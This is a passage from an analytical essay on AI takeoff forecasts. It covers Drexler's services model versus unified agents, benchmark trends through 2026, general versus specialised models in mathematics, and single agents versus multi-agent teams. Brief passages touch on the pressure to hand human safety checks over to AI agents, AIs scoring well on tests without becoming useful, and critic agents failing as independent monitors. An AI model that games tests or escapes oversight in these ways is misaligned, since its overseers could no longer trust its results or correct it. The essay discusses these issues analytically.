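Speed can still affect the order indirectly, because people do not speed up when their machines do. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In a review of Drexler's report, quoted by Hanson, Peter McCluskey imagined AI services searching for a cure for cancer while people checked each part of the work for safety. He thought the checks might delay the cure by hours or by months compared with using an agent, and found the example "close enough to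 be unsettling".

If technology advances ten times as fast, a month of checking delays as much progress as ten months did before. A company that was happy to wait for its staff to review a plan might then let an AI direct the work instead. Speeding up services and agents equally doesn't change which comes first in the numerical model, but in practice it would increase the pressure to turn services into an agent just as the services' lead was shrinking.

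### Jumps or trends since 2019

Broad measures of AI progress since 2019 have mostly followed trends, some of which have become steeper. One measure is how long a software task can take a person before AI models usually fail at it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, this length had been doubling about every seven months, or a little more than tripling each year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, found that new models were continuing a faster trend that had begun in 2024. Their estimates of the current doubling time were 4 and 4.5 months. Doubling every four months is an eightfold increase each year.

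There may have been another change in October 2025. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating progress at the AI company Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that the company's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of test scores and then began to gain about 29, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the new rate, the models would take a year to get about one year ahead of the old trend, whereas a discontinuity would have put them there all at once.

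METR also tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and got estimates ranging from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which is hardly a change, to 2.9 times. METR (2026) adds in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that progress sped up at one leading company, but they can't check why.

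Smooth trends can produce abrupt results. In July 2023, the best models did little better than random guessing on a test of PhD-level science questions. About 18 months later, the best models outscored experts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes similar progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. They struggled with high-school competitions in 2024, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by late 2026 had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions with million-dollar rewards. A mathematician who cared only about unsolved problems would have seen almost no progress until 2026 and then a great deal at once, while someone who also followed the competitions would have seen steady improvement.

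The sources of progress look less lumpy than its results. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared data sets and network architectures from 2019 to 2026 to see which had improved pretraining more. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel reports that better data explained more of the improvement. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial examples. Hanson would have expected this series of small innovations, though the study did not cover later stages of training. The first reasoning models, which developers trained to work through school mathematics and simple coding problems, may have been a larger single advance, since the same method then proved useful in many other fields.

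On the whole, this record fits Christiano's picture better than the idea of a single decisive insight. Companies sold each generation of models, and customers built products with it before the next arrived. But each generation has also been better than the last at acting as an agent, so the record does not show that services will reach transformative capability first.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

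The main disagreement is now about how much AI research will speed up once AI does most of it. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The advances in mathematics impressed him, and he thinks AI research has even more to gain from the same kind of work. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence of AI finding profound new fields. But AI companies mainly want methods that make models measurably better, and an AI can look for those by trying a huge number of combinations.

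One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is much of the difficulty, because an AI can learn to score well on a test without becoming more useful. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also thinks today's models are worse than people at almost everything outside a few well-measured fields. On his forecast, AI automates research while its abilities are still narrow, and general ability follows within about a year. That is close to Drexler's sequence, but services would have very little time to spread through the economy.

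METR's report persuaded several forecasters to expect faster progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the report, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also says that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more work just to keep progress at its new speed.

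The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, changed its mind most visibly. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) calculated that if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now think an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

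Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. This is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be careful with the model's next forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that small changes in acceleration can shift dates dramatically. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

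In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI researchers, working with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, can keep finding improvements long enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months.

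The disagreement is about whether *r* stays above 1. Erdil's 20% does not directly contradict MacAskill and Moorhouse's even odds, because theirs had no deadline. Erdil's estimates leave services much more time. If full automation comes in 2040, businesses have about 14 years to reorganise around AI services, which could transform the economy well before any agent can do everything. If Kokotajlo is right, most businesses will still be adopting the services of 2026 when far more capable systems appear.

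Christiano now also takes short timelines seriously, and in *Paul Christiano* (2026), another of Patel's interviews, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. The economy has not yet come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived that soon and quickly set off explosive growth, there might be no time for the four-year doubling he once expected to come first. Capabilities could then rise smoothly, as he predicted in 2018, and still produce a fast takeoff by his economic definition.

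## One general model compared with many specialised ones

Which kind of system gains more from faster research depends partly on whether developers get better results from training one network on many subjects together or a separate network on each. Drexler and Shah disagreed about this in 2019, and developers have since trained enough systems of both kinds to test much of what they said.

### The exchange between Drexler and Shah

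By 2019, end-to-end training had produced striking results in game playing, robot movement and the design of neural networks. Drexler doubted that it would extend to everything a general system has to do. He asked what it would mean to train one system end to end for conversation, driving and AI research. Its developers would have to choose its inputs, internal design, form of output and measure of success, and the right choices differ from task to task. A driving system turns camera images into steering and braking, and its developers might measure success by the miles it drives without an accident. A conversational system takes in words and produces words, and success is much harder to define. General ability therefore involves many separate paths from input to result, with no single goal to train towards.

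Training one model on many tasks was difficult even for video games. When DeepMind trained agents to play several Atari games, each game awarded points on its own scale, so researchers had to keep adjusting the scores to get a useful training signal from every game. Skill at one game was also hard to transfer to similar games, and Drexler saw even less reason to expect a benefit across radically different tasks.

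He also argued that specialised components learn more thoroughly and are easier to reuse. A system that learns about people only from driving will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour could learn from both settings and be reused in a household robot. He also told Shah that fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few direct links. If so, a network gains little from learning both.

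Shah supported his view that integrated systems eventually win on any given task with the recent history of machine learning and two examples from human thought. First, academics who work in two fields sometimes make big contributions that more experienced specialists could not, because they carry ideas and intuitions from one field to the other. Second, despite a huge amount of work in psychology, our intuitive sense of other people is still far better than our explicit theories about them. The second example is weaker, because a service does not have to store its knowledge as an explicit theory and can be a neural network as opaque as anyone's intuition.

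Shah and Drexler were partly addressing different questions. Shah's claim was about one task at a time, and Drexler could accept it for every task and still expect a separate network for each. They disagree about whether learning one task makes a network better at others. A reader of their exchange suggested testing this by training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether further training strengthens the connections. It should do so if the game player's internal processing is at all useful for translating Greek.

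The choice is also a matter of degree. The commenter who imagined several programs sending their errors back to a shared language service was making a general point, that developers can pass training signals along all, some or none of the links between services. For example, they could train the translator and the spelling corrector together and train the route planner separately. Drexler allows for this in his report, where he says that distinct components can still be deeply integrated in how they represent information.

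### Text as a common format

Some of the best early evidence for shared training was in Drexler's own report. Google had trained a single network to translate 12 language pairs, with the same number of parameters (278 million) as its model for one pair. The network came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models, and its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar across languages. Later multilingual models were much larger and improved on these results. Drexler used this work to show that a system with broad knowledge can stick to a bounded task. It is equally good evidence that one network can learn a dozen related jobs with little loss in performance, and eventually with a gain.

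French and Spanish have far more in common than Greek and organic synthesis, so the result could not settle the larger question. Language models went much further because text gave developers a common format. A chemistry paper, a Greek grammar and a computer program can all be strings of characters, and the training task for each is to predict what comes next. Nearly every subject people write about can therefore share one kind of input, one kind of output and one measure of success. This answered Drexler's question about what end-to-end training on everything could mean, and in 2023 he granted that it weakened his case.

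His point about sparse links may still be true of the facts in each field. But two subjects can share few facts and still require the same skills, such as following a long argument, noticing a contradiction or abandoning an approach that isn't working. A general model could gain from these shared skills even if facts about Greek verbs never help it plan a chemical reaction.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

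Mathematics offers the clearest comparison because developers first did well with specialised systems and then did better with general ones. Many of the results below come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest where the best school students attempt six problems worth seven points each.

| Date | System | Result | How specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points at the Olympiad | Separate systems for different kinds of problem |
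| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points | General model with extra mathematical training |
| July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | Five of six problems | General reasoning model |
| May 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | General reasoning model |
| October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 722 manuscripts | Mostly one prompt per problem |

The 2024 entry looked a lot like a small collection of services. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems by hand into formal language. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either of the two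 combinatorics problems. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof's training was highly specialised. Few people write proofs in Lean, so the developers adapted Google's general model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into formal statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million problems. AlphaProof trained on these by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only proofs that Lean had confirmed. When given a hard contest problem, AlphaProof generated variations of it and trained only on those until it found a solution. This amounts to building a new specialist for a single problem, much as Drexler's development service is supposed to do.

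But the specialised systems relied a good deal on general models. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and Gemini translated its practice problems. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, therefore has reason in *Import AI 458* to count the 2024 medal among the achievements of language models. Clark attributes results as different as passing a bar exam and finding software flaws to one underlying technology.

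A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that the developers had prepared this general model for the competition with further reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a selection of high-quality solutions, and general hints about Olympiad problems.

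OpenAI's entry was probably more general. Scientific American describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the Olympiad. It also solved five problems, though OpenAI arranged its own grading by former medallists. Critics complained that the company had said little about the cost or the training data, so outsiders could not tell how much mathematics the general training had included.

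These contests are not a controlled comparison, because the problems changed from one year to the next, the general models' developers had another year of progress to draw on, and nobody has published the computing power each system used. A 2025 version of AlphaProof might have won gold too. The general models have a clearer advantage in that they needed nobody to translate the problems, and their developers could use the same abilities elsewhere. Two months after the Olympiad, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that this built directly on the mathematical result. Programming is closely related to mathematics, though, so this shows transfer only between similar fields.

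### Research problems and distant ideas

In February 2026, OpenAI tried one of these models on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. The mathematicians who set the problems had solved them but not yet published the solutions. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that, after experts commented on the model's ten attempts, the company judged at least five likely to be correct. It had initially thought a sixth was right but withdrew that view. People interacted with the model during the work, so it was not fully autonomous.

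Three months later, a general model solved a famous open problem alone. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a carefully rescaled grid gives more. Most mathematicians believed that nobody could do much better. The old and new constructions give roughly

old: *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

new: *n*^(1 + *δ*)

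In the old formula *C* is a constant, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In the new formula the extra part is a fixed number, *δ*, which the mathematician Will Sawin showed can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) says that the model had no training specific to mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies, and that nobody had aimed it specifically at this problem.

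The proof bears directly on Drexler's argument about sparse links. Its main tools come from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary integers. Specialists in that field already knew the tools well but were surprised that they could answer a question about points in a plane. If separate services handled geometry and number theory, the geometry service could have called the other one, but only if something in the system had identified number theory as possibly useful, and very few mathematicians would have suspected that it was. A network that has learned both subjects can find such a link by chance, without anyone having built a channel for it.

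This supports Shah's example of the academic who works in two fields. However, the link is still within mathematics, and people already knew a simple version of it, since Erdős's construction can also be understood through the Gaussian integers, a number system. Drexler also expected some links between fields, though only rare ones. But a few rare links can be very valuable in research, because specialists have already tried the easy connections within each field.

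The general models also became cheap to use on such problems. In August, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to all ten would cost about $2,000, or $200 each, at an existing model's prices. People then used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model translated them into formal language. In 2024 those jobs had required two provers, a separate translation model and human experts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists new results from it in fields as varied as coding theory, group theory and quantum complexity.

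In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one problem in eleven led to a result worth posting. The model received a single prompt for most problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The single prompts show that people did not build a special scaffold for each problem, but they don't indicate how much mathematics went into the training.

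The proof checker is one specialised part that general models have not replaced. Lean, for example, follows fixed rules and does not learn. Mathematicians trust it because it is small, separate and predictable, so there is little reason to replace it with a neural network. Drexler's case for distinct parts is strongest for work like this, where one part has to catch another's mistakes.

### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

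General models do best when problems can be put into words and each one is different, while specialised networks do well when the data look nothing like text or the same job comes up millions of times.

Protein structure is an example of unusual data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) described a network designed around the geometry of such chains. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method was off by nearly three. AlphaFold later became less specialised. The 2024 version uses one network for proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it outperformed many tools designed for just one of those jobs. Integration helped within molecular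 biology, although the network still cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

Weather forecasting is similar. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a model that takes in 227 measurements at each of more than a million points in the atmosphere. That is about 235 million numbers, far too many to enter in a chat window. GraphCast has only about 37 million parameters and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Because the comparison was with a physical simulation, it shows that a specialised model can be accurate and need little computation, but it does not rule out a general model matching it. In practice there is little need for a general model to do so, because it can run GraphCast as a tool.

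For routine work with text, the main advantage of specialised models is lower cost. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the chip company Nvidia, argue that most of what agents do is repetitive and narrow. An agent may call a model hundreds of times to pick a tool, fill in a form or summarise a page. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They propose recording an agent's calls, sorting them into recurring tasks and training a small model for each task. They estimate that small models could take over about 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

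The total cost falls by much less than the price per call. If all calls are equally long and small models that are 20 times cheaper handle 60% of them, the total cost falls to 0.4 + 0.6/20, or 43% of the original. Even if the small models were free, the remaining calls would still cost 40% of the original total. The figures are also estimates from reading how the agents work, not from running them with small models.

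A specialist also has to earn back the cost of building it. If that cost is *F*, and each request costs *g* with the general model and *s* with the specialist, the specialist pays for itself after this many requests:

*F* / (*g* − *s*)

Suppose it costs $50,000 to prepare a small model that handles a request for a quarter of a cent, while a general model charges five cents. The small model becomes cheaper overall after a little over a million requests, so it is worth building for a bank that sorts ten million messages a year but not for a mathematician with one open problem. AI could lower the preparation cost by doing that work itself, which would favour specialised models, while falling prices for general models would favour using those instead.

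The essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists among Drexler's later insights that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks, and the evidence on cost fits that. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* makes the stronger claim that "modular" systems, in which a manager contracts each job out to an expert, will dominate over generalists in the near term. It argues that developers could already assemble a modular system that matched or beat people at a varied list of activities, but could not yet build a generalist that did. Modular systems kept that advantage for about a year, at least in mathematics.

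### Experts inside a network and routers between networks

Developers have also found ways to get some of the savings of specialisation inside a general model. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers of the network contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that chooses among them. For each fragment of text *x*, the gate gives every expert a weight *g*ᵢ(*x*) and runs only the few with the highest weights. If *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, the layer's output is the weighted sum over the chosen experts:

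*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

For example, a hypothetical model could have 64 experts with a billion parameters each and use two at a time. Its experts would hold 64 billion parameters in total, but running them would take only about as much computation as running a network with 2 billion.

Drexler's translation example from 2017 was a mixture-of-experts model, but such a model is not modular in his sense. He wants developers to be able to identify the parts, train them intensively and test them separately. He writes in a section title of his report that structure comes from "composing components, not partitioning unitary systems", and a mixture-of-experts model is a partitioned unitary system. Developers do not assign the experts roles, and the gate may choose different experts from one word to the next. Such a model probably has no medical expert that a hospital could buy separately.

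Drexler gives a reason to see a continuum between mixture-of-experts models and collections of services. The gate in such a model selects experts by comparing vectors, as his proposed task space would select services, and he finds the same operation in many other parts of neural networks. The mechanisms are similar, but by that standard any large network would be a collection of services, and so would a brain.

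A router, by contrast, chooses between complete models. It estimates how likely each one is to answer a request correctly and weighs that against the price. Suppose a correct answer is worth a dollar. For an easy request, a small model is right 95% of the time and costs one cent, so it is worth 94 cents on average after its price is subtracted. A large model is right 98% of the time but costs 20 cents, so it is worth 78 cents. For a hard request, the small model is right only 30% of the time and the large one 80%, so they are worth 29 and 60 cents. The router should send the easy request to the small model and the hard one to the large model.

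Another method tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer looks poor. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested this in *FrugalGPT* and matched the best single model of the time at up to 98% lower cost. The largest saving came from a favourable case. The method also works only if something can recognise a poor answer.

Routing counts as modular in Drexler's sense. The models are separate products, the router sends requests through a channel that people can monitor, and a company can test or replace one model without retraining the rest. Routing supports his forecast more strongly when the models have different abilities. A router that chooses between a protein predictor, a weather model and a theorem prover divides the work by competence, as he expected, whereas one that chooses between a large and a small general model divides it mainly by price, since the large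 model could do all of it.

### The same weights, organised differently

Evidence since 2019 supports Shah's view of training over Drexler's for difficult reasoning that people can express in words. Broadly trained models are better at mathematics than the earlier specialised systems, and they can also write software. Drexler was closer to right about repetitive work and data that text does not capture well, though even there, general models increasingly control when specialised ones are used.

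But whether a system acts as a service or a unified agent depends on how people use its models. OpenAI gave its October model thousands of separate problems, mostly with one prompt each, and an attempt at one theorem could end once it produced a manuscript. That is a bounded service by Drexler's definition, even though a single general model supplied it. In the earlier publishing house example, specialised models from several companies worked towards one five-year goal, so the whole system was closer to a unified agent than OpenAI's model was, although its parts were modular.

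The operator of a general model also chooses between running one copy for a month and running a thousand copies for an hour. The better choice depends on how much one copy can keep track of and how much is lost when copies pass work to one another, and mathematics exam scores don't measure either of these.

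## One agent compared with a coordinated team

Developers can integrate a system both when they train it and when they run it. A model that works alone keeps what it has read, tried and concluded in one place. When several copies of the model share a job, each knows only its own work and what the others pass on. A collection of services has the same problem, even if every service calls the same network. Experiments that compare one agent with a team therefore give some idea of what a modular system gains or loses at run time.

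### How a team does a job

The most common design has a lead agent and several helpers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a team that searches the web to answer difficult questions. One of its test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team works roughly like this:

1. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context, which is the text a model can take into account at once. The system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent could otherwise lose the plan.
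2. It starts several helpers, usually three to five at a time. Each gets a goal, a format for its answer, advice on sources and limits on what to cover. One might take the chip makers and another the software companies.
3. Each helper searches, judges the results and searches again. It has its own context and cannot see the others' work.
4. The helpers send back short findings. The lead agent combines them and starts more helpers if something is missing.
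5. Another agent matches the claims to their sources, and the user receives the report.

On Anthropic's internal research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 helpers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked to identify a group of board members, the team found them, while a single agent searching for them one after another did not.

Anthropic thinks such teams work mainly because they use more tokens. On a public test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The 90.2% figure therefore reflects both dividing the work and doing more of it.

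### What a team gains and loses

A team can save time when the parts of a job don't depend on each other. Anthropic cut the time it took to answer complex questions by up to 90% by running helper agents, and each helper's searches, in parallel. Helpers also start with a fresh context. Models use long contexts imperfectly, so a helper that has read only the three documents it needs may understand them better than an agent that has read a hundred others.

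Splitting can help even more when a job is long and one mistake ruins it. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If three fresh copies do each step and the majority answer is used, two of them will be wrong on the same step only about three times in a million, provided their mistakes are independent. The chance of completing the job rises to about 99.7%, but this takes three times the computation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) mentions a system that completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps.

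However, copies of one model often make the same mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that giving copies different role names does not make them independent, and that a critic that sees the same misleading context as the agent it checks is not an outside check. Team members are more likely to be independent if they have different models, sensors, permissions or owners, but such a team is closer to the collection of services that Drexler imagined.

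The main loss comes from passing work on. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a standard result from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* a message that another agent writes from *C*. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

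*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

A summary *M* cannot contain more information about the answer than the material *C* it summarises, and it may leave out useful details. An agent that used all of *C* perfectly would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only *M*. But real models overlook things in long contexts, so they may do better with a good summary than with the full text. The inequality also doesn't apply to a team that collects evidence a single agent would never have had time to find.

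Teams also fail in more ordinary ways. Anthropic's early lead agents started 50 helpers for simple questions. When helpers got vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined seven popular frameworks for building teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to a summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from breakdowns between agents, including conflicting assumptions and missing context, and the rest came from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. Better models will probably avoid some of these mistakes, but they can't supply details they weren't given.

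Discussion among agents does not reliably correct errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed runs and found that many failures emerged only after agents had seen one another's answers. Agents agreed too early or dropped a correct minority view.

### Comparisons on an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. The other three had a central coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. The table gives the average score of a single agent and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team changed it.

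| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can study the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft may take three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could have checked both immediately.

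Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of tasks. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of validation cases on two coding benchmarks. It calls the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle. The pattern resembles Shah's moving frontier, because a better model may no longer need a team for an old task but still need one for a harder task. Six benchmarks are too few to be sure, though. The Minecraft teams may have done badly because the steps depended on one another, rather than because a single agent was already good at the task.

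The teams and the single agent may not have used equal amounts of computation in these tests. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of turns, and elsewhere that they matched total tokens, but they also report that teams had 58% to 515% more overhead than a single agent. If teams used more computation, their losses are more striking, and their gain in financial analysis may come partly from the extra computation.

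Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more tightly by giving each system the same number of tokens for reasoning. They compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. The best kind of team, in which two agents answered and then criticised each other, averaged 38.0%, and one that split the question into parallel parts averaged 34.2%. Teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but that is too few for either design to reason usefully. The control was still imperfect, because Google's Gemini models tended to stop well short of their allowance in a single call, while a team made several calls and produced more visible reasoning.

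Many studies compare a team with one agent that answers only once. A fairer rival for a group debate is a vote, in which a model answers the question several times and the most common answer wins. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read one another's latest answers each time, the tokens they use would pay for this many independent answers:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) *K*(*K* − 1) *r*

where *r* is the fraction of the tokens in a single call that make up the answer, as opposed to the question. For example, if *r* is 1/4, five agents that debate for three rounds use as many tokens as 25 independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives this formula and uses the idea behind it to re-examine nine published studies. In one, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents 71.5%, so the debate seemed to help. But a vote among the five agents'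 first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The agents would have done better not to talk.

Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also included a stronger rival, such as a vote. In 53 of those, teams had no advantage over the stronger rival. On average, teams scored about four percentage points lower than rivals that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average is weak evidence about teams in general.

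### Paying for more agents

People with a valuable job to do can spend more on a team than on a single agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this extra spending on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent can run a finished program and read its documentation, but has to rebuild it without seeing the code. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, did better than one copy but cost three to seven times as much. They also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, even though some of the helpers could work in parallel.

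Most of the benefit came from exploring the program before writing code. When the helpers only explored and planned, and the lead agent did all the writing and testing, the team did as well as one that divided all the work, at half the cost. With sixteen exploring helpers that used Luna, a much less expensive model, a strong lead agent came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. But when Luna helpers wrote the code, the result was worse than the lead agent working alone. Using more than four programmers didn't improve results either, because they split the program into more files that the lead agent then had to fit together.

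These results fit Ngo's doubts about dividing up the writing of an essay. Gathering facts about a program is easy to divide, but writing the program requires someone to keep the whole design in mind. On another benchmark, helpers were most useful for writing code, but the benchmark's developers had already decided how the parts of the program would fit together and supplied that layout.

Samway and colleagues did not give the single agent the team's budget, which might have let it catch up by making several attempts. They also found that teams gained most on the easier programs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that teams help only where one agent does badly. The quality of the lead agent mattered a great deal, as a mid-range model with Luna helpers still scored about 10% lower than Sol alone.

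Teams can grow much larger without a lead agent. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft gave up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol a shared workspace, a message system and a searchable record of their findings. Each copy repeatedly found a useful task, announced that it was working on it, tested its work and merged it into the shared project. On the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, with a six-hour limit, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. For one program, the document converter pandoc, 1,024 agents passed 55.06% of the tests, compared with 50.94% for 128 and 33.89% for one.

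Larger teams used more computation within the same time limit. The team size doubled seven times between one agent and 128, and each doubling added an average of about 1.4 points. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight agents first exceeded that level at the 90-minute check. The extra agents are poor value for anyone short of money, but they may be worthwhile for someone with plenty of chips and little time. The company or country with the most to gain from being first is likely to be in the latter position, so it might use a large team even if a single agent would be more efficient.

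### How much the scaffold matters

A single agent's performance can depend more on its scaffold than on whether it has helpers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has a standard scaffold that gives every model the same minimal interface.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly with the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once a game grew long, also dropped the oldest moves. The model could see brief notes on its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from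 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as many tokens.

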